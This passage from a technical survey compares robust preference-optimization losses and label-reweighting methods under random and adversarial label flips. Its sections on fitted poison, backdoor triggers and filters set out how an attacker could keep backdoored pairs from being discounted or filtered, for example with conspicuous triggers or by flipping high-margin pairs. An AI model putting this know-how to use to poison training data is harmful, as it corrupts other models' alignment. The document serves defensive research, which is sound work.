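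| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | σ(−m)σ(m)^(1/β′) / average | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| ROPO, α = 14 | [4α/(1 + α)²]σ(−m)(1 + ασ(m)) | 0 | 0.25 | 2.3% |
| Hölder-DPO in theory, γ = 2 | σ(m)^γ σ(−m) | 0 | 0 | 0.05% |
| Hölder-DPO as trained, γ = 2 | γ(1 + γ)σ(m)^γ σ(−m)² | 0 | 0 | 1% |

Redescending does not guarantee a low poison share. At γ = 1, Hölder-DPO as trained still redescends, but the coefficients of clean pairs shrink so quickly that the flipped pair has exactly the same share as under plain DPO. The flipped pair's share is far lower under ROPO, even though ROPO doesn't redescend.

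### Whether Dr. DPO redescends

For any finite β′, Dr. DPO's weight on a pair approaches zero as the model contradicts the pair's label more strongly. Fujisawa and colleagues nevertheless list Dr. DPO among the losses that do not redescend, and their claim depends on the denominator of the weight. The denominator is an average over the whole contaminated dataset in the gradient at the start of their proof, but over only the flipped pairs in the theorem itself. With the theorem's denominator, the flipped pairs have an average weight of one however strongly the model contradicts them, and a single flipped pair has a weight of exactly one. Dr. DPO then behaves like plain DPO in the limit.

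The Dr. DPO loss implies that the denominator of each pair's weight is an average over the whole dataset. The influence formula applies to a vanishingly small contaminated fraction, so nearly all the terms in that average come from clean pairs and keep it well above zero. The weight of a strongly contradicted pair therefore goes to zero, which makes Dr. DPO redescending.

The theorem's denominator describes a training batch that contains only flipped pairs. The weights in such a batch still average one, so they cannot discount the batch as a whole. If 40% of pairs are flipped at random and each batch has four pairs, 2.6% of batches contain only flipped pairs.

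### Results under random flips

Liang and colleagues tested ROPO on two 7-billion-parameter models, flipping 20% or 40% of the labels at random. For general instructions (UltraFeedback), GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. For Reddit posts (TL;DR), it compared their summaries with the preferred summaries in the dataset. The table shows win rates without added flips and with 40% of the labels flipped.

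| Loss | Mistral, UltraFeedback | Mistral, TL;DR | Llama 2, UltraFeedback | Llama 2, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 → 82.7 | 63.0 → 49.6 | 60.5 → 54.0 | 56.8 → 35.2 |
| cDPO | 76.3 → 58.9 | 59.4 → 49.4 | 54.0 → 54.2 | 52.2 → 43.0 |
| rDPO | 87.0 → 83.2 | 62.4 → 52.6 | 57.8 → 55.9 | 54.8 → 46.0 |
| ROPO | 91.1 → 87.7 | 79.0 → 75.8 | 68.9 → 66.7 | 78.8 → 79.2 |

ROPO lost at most about 3 points, while DPO lost between 6 and 22. ROPO was also 16 to 22 points better on the summaries with no added flips. Liang and colleagues attribute this lead to errors already in the data, but the new pairs that ROPO adds could also have helped.

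An ablation on Mistral and UltraFeedback separates the effect of the loss from that of the other components. With 40% of pairs flipped, the robust loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%. Adding filtering raised it further to 88.1%, and the added pairs then lowered it slightly to 87.7%. The loss therefore contributed about twice as much as filtering in this test, although Liang and colleagues describe filtering as the most effective component. Without added flips, the loss alone scored 89.2%, below DPO's 90.6%, but they took the DPO figure from an earlier published model instead of training their own.

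Fujisawa and colleagues tested Hölder-DPO with up to 40% of the training labels randomly flipped. They used LoRA to train compressed versions of their largest models, which had 8 and 12 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's answers over the preferred responses in OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, with 40% of the training labels flipped.

| Loss | Ministral 8B | NeMo 12B |
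|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

The losses that discount contradicted pairs did better than plain DPO, while rDPO did slightly worse. Hölder-DPO also beat the other losses on three smaller models.

In a test on film reviews with GPT2-large and 40% of the labels flipped, the average sentiment score rose from 0.90 at γ = 1 to 0.94 at γ = 2 and 0.96 at γ = 6. The poor result at γ = 1 is consistent with the calculation above, in which that setting gives flipped pairs the same share as plain DPO.

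Fujisawa and colleagues also use the trained model to find wrong labels. They estimate the flip rate from the model's preference probabilities and mark that fraction of pairs, starting with those whose labels the model assigns the lowest probability. In the film review test, γ = 2 gave an estimated flip rate of 24%, and 93% of the marked pairs had flipped labels, which implies that the method found about 55% of the flips. At γ = 6, the estimate was 41% and the precision was 83%, which implies that it found about 86%.

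These tests favoured methods that rely on disagreement. In the film review data, Fujisawa and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment. In another dataset, where detection was nearly perfect, GPT-4 had written the preferred responses, so the two responses in a pair probably differed recognizably in style. When the better response is obvious, the model can learn the general pattern from the clean pairs and contradict most of the flipped ones.

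### Honest minorities

A loss that discounts contradicted labels also discounts honest disagreement. At γ = 2, Hölder-DPO as trained gives the two possible labels of a pair equal coefficients at every margin, and so does Dr. DPO at β′ = 1. The margin therefore keeps growing in favour of whichever label is more frequent. If 68% of the labels favour one response, both losses push the model towards preferring it 100% of the time, while ROPO with α = 14 settles at 94%.

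This correction is useful if random flips account for the other 32%, but it introduces bias even on clean data if those labels come from people with different views. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss in ROPO partly to preserve softer preferences. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their approach treats the majority opinion as the target and deviations from it as noise, and they consider this inappropriate for subjects such as opinion formation.

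Their analysis of Anthropic's public preference data shows how this can affect safety. Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. In the two removed examples printed in the paper, the user asked for help with something illegal or unethical, neither response refused, and the annotator preferred the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues count these labels as flips because the other response was more helpful, but an annotator concerned about harm could have had good reason for that choice. Removing the suspected errors raised win rates for every loss tested, but GPT-4 was judging general answer quality.

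### How fitted poison gains protection

A loss that discounts hard pairs can also protect an attack. When a model learns a poisoned preference, the poisoned pairs become easy and the clean pairs that contradict them become hard. The loss then discounts those clean pairs, which weakens their ability to correct the model.

In the earlier example of a poisoned topic with 200 pairs, 136 labels favour the worse response and 64 the better one. Suppose the model has reached a margin of 2 towards the worse response. Under plain DPO, the 136 labels then have a combined coefficient of 16 and the 64 opposing labels one of 56, so training reduces the margin to 0.75, where the model prefers the worse response with a probability of 68%. Under Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 or Hölder-DPO as trained at γ = 2, all 200 labels have equal coefficients, so the 136 labels continue to outweigh the 64 and the probability approaches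 100%. Under ROPO it reaches 94%.

ROPO's filter could make this worse. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, it removes the 2,000 with the highest losses. Once the model has learned the poisoned preference, the 64 pairs whose labels oppose it have high losses and will probably be removed.

Stronger discounting gives more protection to poisoned pairs that the model has already fitted. For Hölder-DPO as trained, a pair that the model agrees with at a margin of m has e^((γ − 2)m) times the coefficient of a pair it contradicts equally strongly. At γ = 6, the setting with the highest reward under random flips, one fitted poisoned pair at a margin of 1 offsets about 55 clean pairs that the model contradicts at the same margin.

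The redescending theorem does not rule this out, because its influence calculation starts from a model that was trained on clean data and already contradicts the flipped labels. Fujisawa and colleagues also assume, when estimating the flip rate, that flipped labels have negligible probability near the clean solution. That assumption fails near a poisoned solution, where the poisoned labels are probable.

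### When most pairs are clean

Attackers usually control only a small part of the data, so the model should learn the clean preferences first. At the start of training, when every margin is zero, each of these losses gives all pairs the same coefficient, so the first updates follow the majority, as in plain DPO. If the clean pairs outweigh the flipped ones at that stage, the model begins to contradict the flipped pairs, and a robust loss then discounts them. This works for random flips, and probably for targeted flips spread thinly over many subjects.

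A robust loss protects a behaviour only if clean pairs are the majority of the pairs that determine it. In the poisoned topic they are not, although 98.4% of the labels in the whole dataset are intact. Poisoned pairs with large, aligned gradients can also outweigh the clean ones without being a majority.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* makes this kind of argument for a linear model. Flips should weaken the preference that DPO learns without changing its direction if they are independent of the features and the features are distributed symmetrically. But a minority of flips that depend on the features can pull the first fit towards a wrong direction, and reweighting that starts from this fit stays near it.

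Its simulations show how hard such an error is to correct. With 10% to 40% of labels flipped according to an unrelated feature, DPO's learned direction was off by 0.59 radians on average. Dropping suspicious comparisons reduced the error only to 0.58, and the best method tested reduced it to 0.57. Training on the true labels gave an error of 0.15. The simulations did not include Dr. DPO, ROPO or Hölder-DPO, and no attacker chose the flips. The section on trimming covers Yang and colleagues' comparison of robust losses under targeted flips.

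For backdoors, the result may depend on which preference the model learns first. Suppose a linear model has one harmlessness feature that all pairs share and one trigger feature, and 5% of the pairs are poisoned. If the features are equally strong, the harmlessness margin initially grows (0.95 − 0.05)/0.05 = 18 times as fast as the trigger margin. Under plain DPO, the poisoned pairs' coefficients then rise by more than half, and these pairs keep strengthening the trigger until it overrides harmlessness. Under Hölder-DPO as trained at γ = 2, the poisoned pairs are at a margin of about −2.8 when the harmlessness margin reaches 3. By then, their coefficients have fallen to less than a twentieth of their starting value, and the backdoor almost stops growing.

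If the trigger's feature is four times as strong, its margin grows 16 times as fast and almost keeps up with harmlessness. The poisoned pairs then stay near a margin of zero, where their coefficients are largest, and the model learns the backdoor. An attacker might therefore defeat the discount by choosing a conspicuous trigger. Language models learn many features at once, so this calculation can only suggest what to test. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Fujisawa and colleagues tested their losses against a backdoor.

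## Estimating which pairs are wrong and reversing them

The robust losses discount a contradicted pair by a fixed formula. Other methods estimate how reliable each pair is during training, and some then reverse the labels they judge to be wrong. A flipped pair contains as much information as a correct one, so a method that recognizes the flip can use that information. But reversing a correct label adds a new error.

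### RW-DPO

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, published in October 2026, introduces RW-DPO, which gives each pair an unknown weight w between 0 and 1. The method assumes that the recorded label reports the true preference with probability w and its opposite with probability 1 − w. The probability of the recorded label is then

wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m).

With w = 1, this is plain DPO. With w = 1/2, the probability is 1/2 whatever the margin, so the pair has no effect on training. With w = 0, the model trains on the opposite label. Taking the negative log and differentiating gives the gradient coefficient

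(2w − 1)σ(m)σ(−m) / [wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m)].

Most example weights multiply the loss, but this one is inside the logarithm, so even a small reduction in it matters for a strongly contradicted pair. The table shows the effect on the flipped pair in the 100-pair example with a true margin of 3, assuming all clean pairs keep w = 1.

| Weight of the flipped pair | Gradient coefficient | Poison share |
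|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.262 | 5.3% |
| 0.54 | 0.008 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | −0.047 | None, as the pair now pulls the right way |

For any fixed w between 1/2 and 1, the coefficient falls to zero as the contradiction grows, so the loss redescends.

With a free weight for every pair, the method could explain away any label it liked. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty for weights below 1. The penalty rises as w falls but becomes flat below a chosen "saturation weight", so a full reversal has a finite cost. Training then proceeds as follows:

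1. The model trains with plain DPO, with every weight at 1.
2. The method divides each margin by a robust estimate of the standard deviation of all margins, which gives a scaled margin z. Margins grow during training, and without this step the method would flag more and more pairs.
3. Pairs that the model agrees with keep w = 1, as do pairs that it contradicts by less than a cut c. For stronger contradictions, the first update simplifies to w = (1 − e^(−c))/(1 − e^(−|z|)).
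4. The model trains with the new weights, and the method repeats the last two steps. The penalty resists less once a weight has fallen, so repeated updates can lower it further, sometimes to 0.

The language-model experiments used a cut of 0.85 and a saturation weight of 0.005. With these settings, the weight settles at about 0.90 for a pair that the model contradicts by one robust standard deviation, 0.64 for two and 0.57 for three. No weight can fall below 0.54, so these experiments tested down-weighting and never reversed a label. With a cut of 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3, the method reverses pairs that the model contradicts by at least 1.87 robust standard deviations.

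*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a related loss based on an estimated probability that each pair is flipped. A pair's gradient is zero when that probability is 0.5 and reverses direction when it is higher. According to *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, the estimate comes from a logistic regression on features of the pair, and the method is consistent only if that regression model is correct.

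### How much one label can reveal

Even a perfect model could not identify every flip. Suppose the true margin m* of a pair is known, and the recorded label is equally likely to be correct or flipped. The best rule is to call the label a flip if it goes against the true preference. An honest annotator picks the less preferred response with probability σ(−|m*|), and the rule then wrongly calls the label a flip. If someone flips such a label, it agrees with the true preference, and the rule misses the flip. Either way, the probability of error is

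1/(1 + e^|m*|).

The smallest error any method can achieve from one label is 50% at a margin of 0, 27% at 1, 12% at 2 and 4.7% at 3.

In practice, flipped labels are less common than unflipped ones, so a label that goes against the true margin is weaker evidence of a flip. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped, a label that goes against a true margin of size |m*| is more likely flipped than unflipped only when |m*| exceeds log((1 − ε)/ε). That threshold is 0.85 for 30% flips, 2.2 for 10% and 4.6 for 1%, and many of the attacks described earlier poison only a few per cent of pairs. With 1% flips and a margin of 3, only 17% of the labels that go against the margin are flips, so reversing them all would create about five errors for each one it corrected.

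Finding every flip in a large dataset is harder still. At large margins, the best rule misclassifies a pair with probability of about e^(−|m*|), so it makes about n · e^(−|m*|) errors in a dataset of n pairs. This number falls below one only when the margins exceed log n. For 20,000 pairs, log n is 9.9, a margin at which an honest annotator would choose the less preferred response about once in 20,000 comparisons. At a margin of 3, the best rule would misclassify about 950 of the 20,000 pairs. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves that perfect recovery becomes almost certain as n grows if every margin is at least slightly larger than log n. If a fixed share of pairs has margins below some constant, and flipped and correct labels are equally likely, the chance of perfect recovery goes to zero. Several independent labels for the same pair would ease this limit, but most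 preference datasets have only one.

The paper also proves that, in a linear model with growing margins, RW-DPO finds all but a vanishing share of the flips. The flips can depend on the content of the pairs in any way, provided the initial DPO fit points in the right direction. The proof covers a fixed number of passes, and its bound on the direction error grows at least 3.4-fold with each pass. These guarantees don't cover the settings used for the language model.

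### PLC-DPO

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) also relies on the margin but allows for pairs with no clear winner. It divides each pair's weight among three states. The clean state uses the DPO loss, the flipped state uses the same loss with the labels swapped, and the tied state uses log(1 + e^|m|), which pushes the margin towards zero. The method sets the shares by subtracting a running average from the margin and dividing by a running standard deviation. High values put more weight on the clean state, low values on the flipped state and values near zero on the tied state.

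Subtracting the average margin can make a pair count as evidence for a flip even though the model agrees with its label. For example, this happens to a pair with a margin of 1 when the average is 2. RW-DPO avoids this by scaling the margins without centring them. PLC-DPO reduces the effect by blending its loss with plain DPO, giving its own loss more weight when one state clearly dominates.

The shares are poor estimates of how many labels are wrong. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, the flipped state's share averaged 27% when Cho and colleagues corrupted 5% of the pairs and 47% when they corrupted 30%. They describe the shares as signals for choosing a training action and caution against reading them as an audit of the data.

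### Weights learned from reworded prompts

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) trains a small network to set each pair's weight, an approach known as meta-learning. The network receives the implicit margin and the sum of the two responses' implicit rewards. It outputs a positive weight, so it can reduce a pair's influence but not reverse the pair.

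To train this network, the method makes a trial update to the language model with the current weights, then compares the updated model's preferences on the original prompts and on versions translated into Chinese and back. It adjusts the network without preference labels to make the two sets of preferences agree, using only pairs on which the model is at least 60% confident.

Qu and colleagues prove that ideal weights can recover the clean solution even when the flip rate varies from pair to pair. In the earlier example, where random flips weaken an 80% preference to 68%, labels for the better response need about 1.9 times the weight of the others. In the poisoned topic, where the preference drops to 32%, they need 8.5 times the weight. However, the proof assumes that the outer training step has clean labels and that the weights can vary freely between pairs. The actual network receives only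 two numbers, and neither identifies the topic. A model can also be consistently wrong.

### Results with random flips

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* tested two newer methods, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, alongside cDPO and rDPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Training used 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, and a reward model compared answers to 2,000 prompts with those of DPO trained on clean labels. The win rates of plain DPO, cDPO and rDPO all fell as the flip rate rose. The table shows the results for the two newer methods after two epochs.

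| Labels flipped | PLC-DPO win rate | RW-DPO win rate | Flips that RW-DPO flagged | Clean pairs that RW-DPO flagged | Precision of RW-DPO's flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.8% | 52.8% | – | – | – |
| 10% | 53.7% | 53.4% | 31% | 11% | 24% |
| 20% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 31% | 11% | 40% |
| 30% | 54.0% | 55.1% | 30% | 13% | 50% |

Both methods kept their win rates as the labels got worse. But RW-DPO missed about 70% of the flipped pairs, and with 10% of labels flipped, three out of four pairs it flagged were clean. Reversing the flagged pairs would have added more errors than it removed.

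Finding the added flips therefore can't fully explain the win rates. Both methods also beat DPO without added flips, perhaps because they discounted errors already in UltraFeedback. Yet at a 30% flip rate they agreed with only about 61% of clean held-out labels, compared with 65% for DPO. Another possible explanation is that discounting contradicted pairs lets margins grow faster, which would help in this experiment because DPO was still improving during the second epoch.

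In simulations with a linear model, RW-DPO identified flips far better. When only pairs with true margins of at least 3.5 could be flipped, it found 95% of the flips, and 91% of the pairs it flagged had been flipped. PLC-DPO found 99% of the flips, but only 35% of the pairs it flagged had been flipped. When set to reverse labels, RW-DPO reversed 27% to 85% of the flips, depending on how clear-cut they were, and at least 98% of its reversals were correct. An attacker who flips pairs with high margins and uses no trigger may therefore be making the flips that are easiest to detect, provided the model has first learned the right preferences.

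Cho and colleagues tested a wider range of losses. On Qwen2.5-1.5B with 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO won 61.9% of comparisons with DPO trained on clean labels, while ROPO won 56.9% and Dr. DPO won 33.8%, though this test had only 80 prompts. PLC-DPO and ROPO were closer on the 7-billion-parameter model, where they were compared with DPO trained on the same flipped labels. Averaged over three benchmarks, PLC-DPO won 72.3% of comparisons and ROPO won 69.3% on one dataset with 30% flips, and they won 69.5% and 68.7% on another.

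The two papers disagree about how well PLC-DPO identifies flips. With 20% of labels flipped, Cho and colleagues found that the flipped state had an average share of 47% on flipped pairs and 20% on clean pairs. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, PLC-DPO corrected flipped and clean pairs equally. Timing may explain the difference, because the second analysis recomputed the shares from the final model, which had already trained on every pair twice.

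Qu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with learned weights for one epoch, with 20%, 30% or 40% of the preference pairs randomly flipped. GPT-5.1 compared its answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the same data. On Reddit summaries, the model with learned weights won about 61% of comparisons at every flip rate. On Anthropic's dialogue data, it won 65% at the 20% flip rate and 74% at 30%. Its advantage narrowed at 40%, where it won 41%, lost about 17% and tied the rest.

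| Data | Labels flipped | Average weight, unflipped pairs | Average weight, flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Reddit summaries | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Dialogue | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Dialogue | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 |

A fixed weight of σ(m), which gives the same relative coefficients as Dr. DPO at β′ = 1, did about as well as the learned weights in some settings. On the summaries with 30% flips, the fixed weight won 61.5% of comparisons and the learned weights won 61.1%. With 40% flips, the learned weights still won 61%, but the fixed weight won only 49%.

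### Filters on backdoored data

None of these three papers tests its method against an attacker. The closest evidence comes from Pathmanathan and colleagues, who tried to filter poisoned pairs out of DPO data containing a backdoor. They poisoned 5% of the pairs, selecting them at random, by margin or by gradient, and tested four kinds of filter on models with about 7 billion parameters.

- **High loss:** Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison, however the attacker had selected it.
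- **Low loss:** Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poison selected by margin, but little of the rest.
- **Spectral:** This filter looks for pairs whose internal representations align with the main direction of variation in the dataset. Poisoned and clean pairs did not separate.
- **Gradient clustering:** The clusters made up mostly of poisoned pairs contained only one to five pairs each, too few for their removal to matter.

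Even the best of these results would probably not stop the attack. Removing 60% of the poisoned pairs would leave poisoned pairs equal to 2% of the original dataset, and in the earlier experiments, poisoning 1% of the data selected by margin produced a stronger backdoor in Mistral than poisoning 5% at random. In addition, seven in ten of the removed pairs would be clean.

The high-loss filter fails because the trigger makes the poison easy to fit. All poisoned pairs share a feature that is absent from the clean pairs, and the attacker labels them consistently, so their gradients reinforce each other. Clean labels are less consistent. If a general pattern predicts 73% of them, a model that learns only this pattern cannot reduce its average loss on the clean pairs below 0.58. The trigger allows a much lower loss on the poisoned pairs, especially those selected by margin, which include few of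 the counterproductive flips found in a random selection. That probably explains why the low-loss filter caught mainly the poison selected by margin.

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO use the same signal as the loss filters, since a pair's loss depends only on its margin. Once the model has fitted the poisoned pairs, their margins are positive and RW-DPO leaves their weights at 1. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the model seems to have fitted the poisoned pairs within one epoch.

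Early in training, the weights might still help. In the language-model experiment, RW-DPO began to adjust weights after 43 of 621 updates, when the model had seen about 2,750 pairs. If 5% of these had been poisoned, the model would have seen fewer than 140 examples of the trigger. A model that had not yet learned the trigger would rank the responses in new poisoned pairs opposite to their labels, and RW-DPO would give those pairs less weight. Whether this could prevent a backdoor depends on how quickly the model learns the trigger, which nobody has measured for these methods.

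Training a model to be consistent under rewording might also help against some triggers. If translating a prompt removes the trigger, a backdoored model may prefer different responses for the two versions, and the training signal penalizes that inconsistency. But a trigger based on the prompt's subject would remain after translation.

Detectors that do not rely on the trained model's margins have also done poorly, at least on data with images. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tests several on poisoned preference pairs for image generation. At thresholds that flagged 1% of clean pairs, a detector based on the reward gap between the two images caught 1.1% of poisoned pairs, about what chance would produce. One based on how unusual the chosen image was caught 6.4%. In *DPOison-VL*, filters based on image features also did poorly at separating poisoned from clean pairs.

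### When the first fit is wrong

Methods that use the model's own judgement to correct labels need that judgement to be mostly right at the start. An early error can lead the method to "correct" the labels that contradict it, which Cho and colleagues call self-confirmation. Their default recipe therefore starts with a short period of plain DPO, then phases in the corrections. When they removed both this warm-up and the reliance on confident states, the average win rate against DPO fell from 59.0% to 48.9%, even though they had added no flips.

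With 20% of labels flipped, lengthening the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%. A longer warm-up gives the model more time to learn the majority preference when flips are random, but it also gives the model more time to learn the trigger when there is a backdoor.

RW-DPO's result depends heavily on its starting point because swapping every label and replacing every weight w with 1 − w leaves the probability of the data unchanged. Two opposite models can therefore explain the labels equally well, one by treating them as correct and the other by treating them as reversed. The penalty and the initial DPO fit lead RW-DPO to the model that treats most labels as correct. This is the right choice when most labels are correct, but not on a topic where the attacker controls most of the labels.

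In the poisoned topic example, plain DPO settles where the 136 labels for the worse response and the 64 for the better one each have a combined pull of about 44. Dropping the 64 contradicted labels leaves the pull towards the worse response unopposed. Reversing them makes all 200 labels favour the worse response and raises the combined pull to 64, so reversal does more damage than discarding once an attack has succeeded. A developer who used the flags to check annotators would also suspect the honest annotators.

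The 64 labels have a margin of only 0.75, which might not reach the threshold for reversal. That threshold depends on how widely margins vary across the dataset. But even mild discounting increases the labels' margin and moves it closer to the threshold.

The preference labels alone cannot show which group is honest, but a small set of trusted labels could. Qu and colleagues also trained their weighting network on clean labels, and under random flips this version did about as well overall as the one based on consistency. Trusted labels may matter much more when an attacker controls most of the labels on a topic, provided the trusted labels cover that topic and the weights can depend on it. Yang and colleagues designed their defence for flips chosen by an attacker, but they assume no clean labels and do not try to identify the attacked pairs.

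## Weights, targets and data selection based on reward margins

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO try to identify wrong labels using the implicit margins of the model being trained, but a successful attack distorts those margins. Many other methods use reward margins, which come from an outside judge. A method can multiply a pair's loss by the reward margin, use it to set a target for the implicit margin, or use it to choose which pairs to keep.

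Most of these methods favour pairs with large margins, on the assumption that labelling errors occur mostly on close calls. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) analyses a noise model in which errors become rarer the further a pair is from the boundary between the two labels. The assumption is reasonable for careless annotators but may not hold for an attacker, who can flip the labels on the clearest pairs.

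### Multiplying the loss

Multiplying a pair's DPO loss by its reward margin s changes the gradient coefficient to s · σ(−m). Wang and colleagues proposed this weighting for reward models in 2025 as the Scaled Bradley-Terry loss. Weighting by s is equivalent to showing the model each pair s times.

If s is only the size of the margin, flipping a pair doesn't change it, so random flips have about the same poison share as under plain DPO. But if the flipped pair in the 100-pair example has three times the average reward margin, its share at a true margin of 3 rises from 17% to 38%, so the weights would help an attacker who flips the pairs with the largest reward margins.

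If s keeps its sign and the judge is right, a flipped pair gets a negative weight and pulls the model towards the better response. This pull strengthens as the model learns to prefer that response. With s = −2, the coefficient is −1.9 when the model prefers the better response by a margin of 3, and it approaches −2 as the margin grows. At a margin of 3, swapping the labels back and using a weight of 2 would give a pull of only 0.09 in the same direction, so correcting or dropping such pairs is safer than giving them negative weights.

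Weights can also depend on how stable a pair's implicit margin is. GAPO, the method in *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), gives less weight to pairs whose margins are locally brittle. In its tests, pairs with flipped labels were overrepresented among these. The tests used random flips for models with 2.8 and 7 billion parameters, and length-dependent flips for the smaller model only. Flips that depend on response length follow a consistent pattern, as an attacker's might, but they were not chosen for their effect on training.

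### Setting a target

A target t changes the DPO loss to −log σ(m − t), so the loss becomes small only when the implicit margin is well above t. The derivative with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m − t)), and since 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z), the gradient coefficient is

σ(t − m).

The table compares a target of 2 with a multiplier of 2 for one flipped pair. The margin is calculated from the recorded label, so it is negative while the model still gives the better response a higher reward.

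| Margin of the flipped pair | Plain DPO | Target of 2 | Multiplier of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.993 | 1.905 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.047 | 0.013 |

A target can never raise the coefficient above 1, so it hardly strengthens a flipped pair that the model contradicts. Once the model has fitted the pair to a margin of 3, however, the coefficient is 0.27 with a target of 2, compared with 0.047 under plain DPO. With this target, the margin must reach 5 before the coefficient falls to 0.047. At β = 0.1, the log-probability ratios of the two responses must then differ by 50 instead of 30. An inflated target therefore prolongs a bad pair's influence more than it increases its initial influence. This probably matters most for backdoors, because few clean pairs oppose them.

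Giving every pair the same target also keeps the clean pairs active. With a target of 2, the poison share in the 100-pair example is 3.6% at a true margin of 3, compared with 17% under plain DPO. But the clean margins keep growing, and the share rises to about 18% at a true margin of 5.

It isn't clear which use of the margin works better on ordinary data. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback without added flips and compared its answers with those of plain DPO. The model won 61.3% of comparisons with the score gaps as targets and 53.7% with them as multipliers. After a second epoch the order reversed, with 56.1% for targets and 59.5% for multipliers.

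### Targets based on the model's own margins

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduce γ-PO in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*. The method adjusts each pair's target margin during training. They combine it mainly with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model, averages log-probabilities over tokens and gives every pair the same target. γ-PO raises the target for pairs with large implicit margins and lowers it for pairs with small or negative ones. A penalty keeps the targets close to a base value.

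Lowering the target barely reduces the coefficient of a pair that the model strongly contradicts. The base target in the Mistral 7B experiments was 0.15, and even reducing it to zero would lower the coefficient of a pair with a margin of −3 only from 0.959 to 0.953.

The actual adjustments are much smaller. The published gradient implies that the targets of any two pairs can differ by at most a factor of e^(t₀/τ), where t₀ is the base target and τ is the strength of the penalty. With the Mistral settings (t₀ = 0.15, τ = 10), the largest possible difference is 1.5%. Doubling the base target would raise this only to about 3%.

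Sun and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B with random flips. The table shows the average of three win rates on instruction-following tests. The third column is SimPO with a correction for an assumed error rate, adapted from rDPO.

| Labels flipped | SimPO | SimPO with correction | SimPO with γ-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9% | 27.1% | 29.0% |
| 10% | 24.9% | 25.9% | 26.3% |
| 20% | 23.1% | 24.1% | 24.7% |

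γ-PO had the highest score in every row, but it lost 4.3 points between 0% and 20% flips, slightly more than SimPO's 3.8. These results therefore show a better model at each flip rate, but no greater resistance to flips. The small differences between targets also make it doubtful that they caused the improvement.

Sun and colleagues interpret γ-PO as label smoothing that adapts to each pair. They derive this by matching the values of the two losses, but the gradients differ. Raising a target increases the gradient coefficient, while smoothing a label reduces it.

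### Targets from comparisons between preferences

In Chittepu and colleagues' approach, an annotator looks at two preference pairs and says which shows the stronger preference. They avoid numerical ratings because annotators who agree on the better response may still disagree about how much better it is. Their method, DPO-PoP, uses the implicit margin of the weaker pair as the target for the stronger one. A slowly updated copy of the model computes this target, which the method limits to between 0 and 10.

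The model trains only on the stronger pair in each comparison, so the comparisons also weight the examples. The default setup has twice as many comparisons as pairs. If the pairs are drawn at random, the average pair appears in four comparisons and is used for training in two of them.

The effect of a flipped pair would depend on how the annotator understands the question. An annotator who asks how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one would see a negative difference, so the pair would lose nearly every comparison and drop out of training. An annotator who considers only the size of the quality gap could rank a flipped pair with a wide gap above almost all others. The model would then train on that pair about twice as often as on the average pair, usually with a positive target. These outcomes are inferences from the loss formula.

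On Llama 3.2 3B with UltraFeedback scores, DPO-PoP with random sampling won 62.4% of comparisons with plain DPO, and using score gaps directly as targets won about the same share, 61.3%. The difference was larger, 62.2% against 56.9%, when GPT-4.1-mini made the comparisons on a set of 5,000 pairs.

The win rate of this version fell as Chittepu and colleagues reversed more comparisons at random. It stayed between 56% and 59% when they instead added errors mainly to comparisons between preferences of similar strength. In both tests, the responses within each pair kept their correct labels, so the results don't show how the method handles flipped pairs.

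### Keeping pairs with large margins

Selection gives some pairs a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue that labelling noise makes a model learn preferences that are too weak, and that selecting pairs with large margins offsets this. Their analysis adds a random error to the reward difference, which is unlikely to reverse the preference when the difference is large. An attacker's flips would not become less likely as the difference grows.

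Their selection method, BeeS, combines margins from two sources. One is an existing reward model. The other is a small language model trained with DPO on 2,000 pairs drawn at random from the dataset. BeeS converts each margin into a probability that the label is right, rising in a straight line from 0 at a margin of −2 to 1 at an upper limit U. If the two probabilities are p and q, the combined probability is

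pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

A low margin from either source can push a pair far down the ranking. If U is 8 for both sources, margins of 6 and −1 become probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, which combine to 0.31. A pair with two margins of 3 gets 0.5. If one source gives a margin of −2 or less, the combined probability is zero unless the other source gives a probability of 1.

Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 2,000 pairs selected in different ways and used GPT-4 to judge the results. They did not flip any labels, so the errors in the data were natural.

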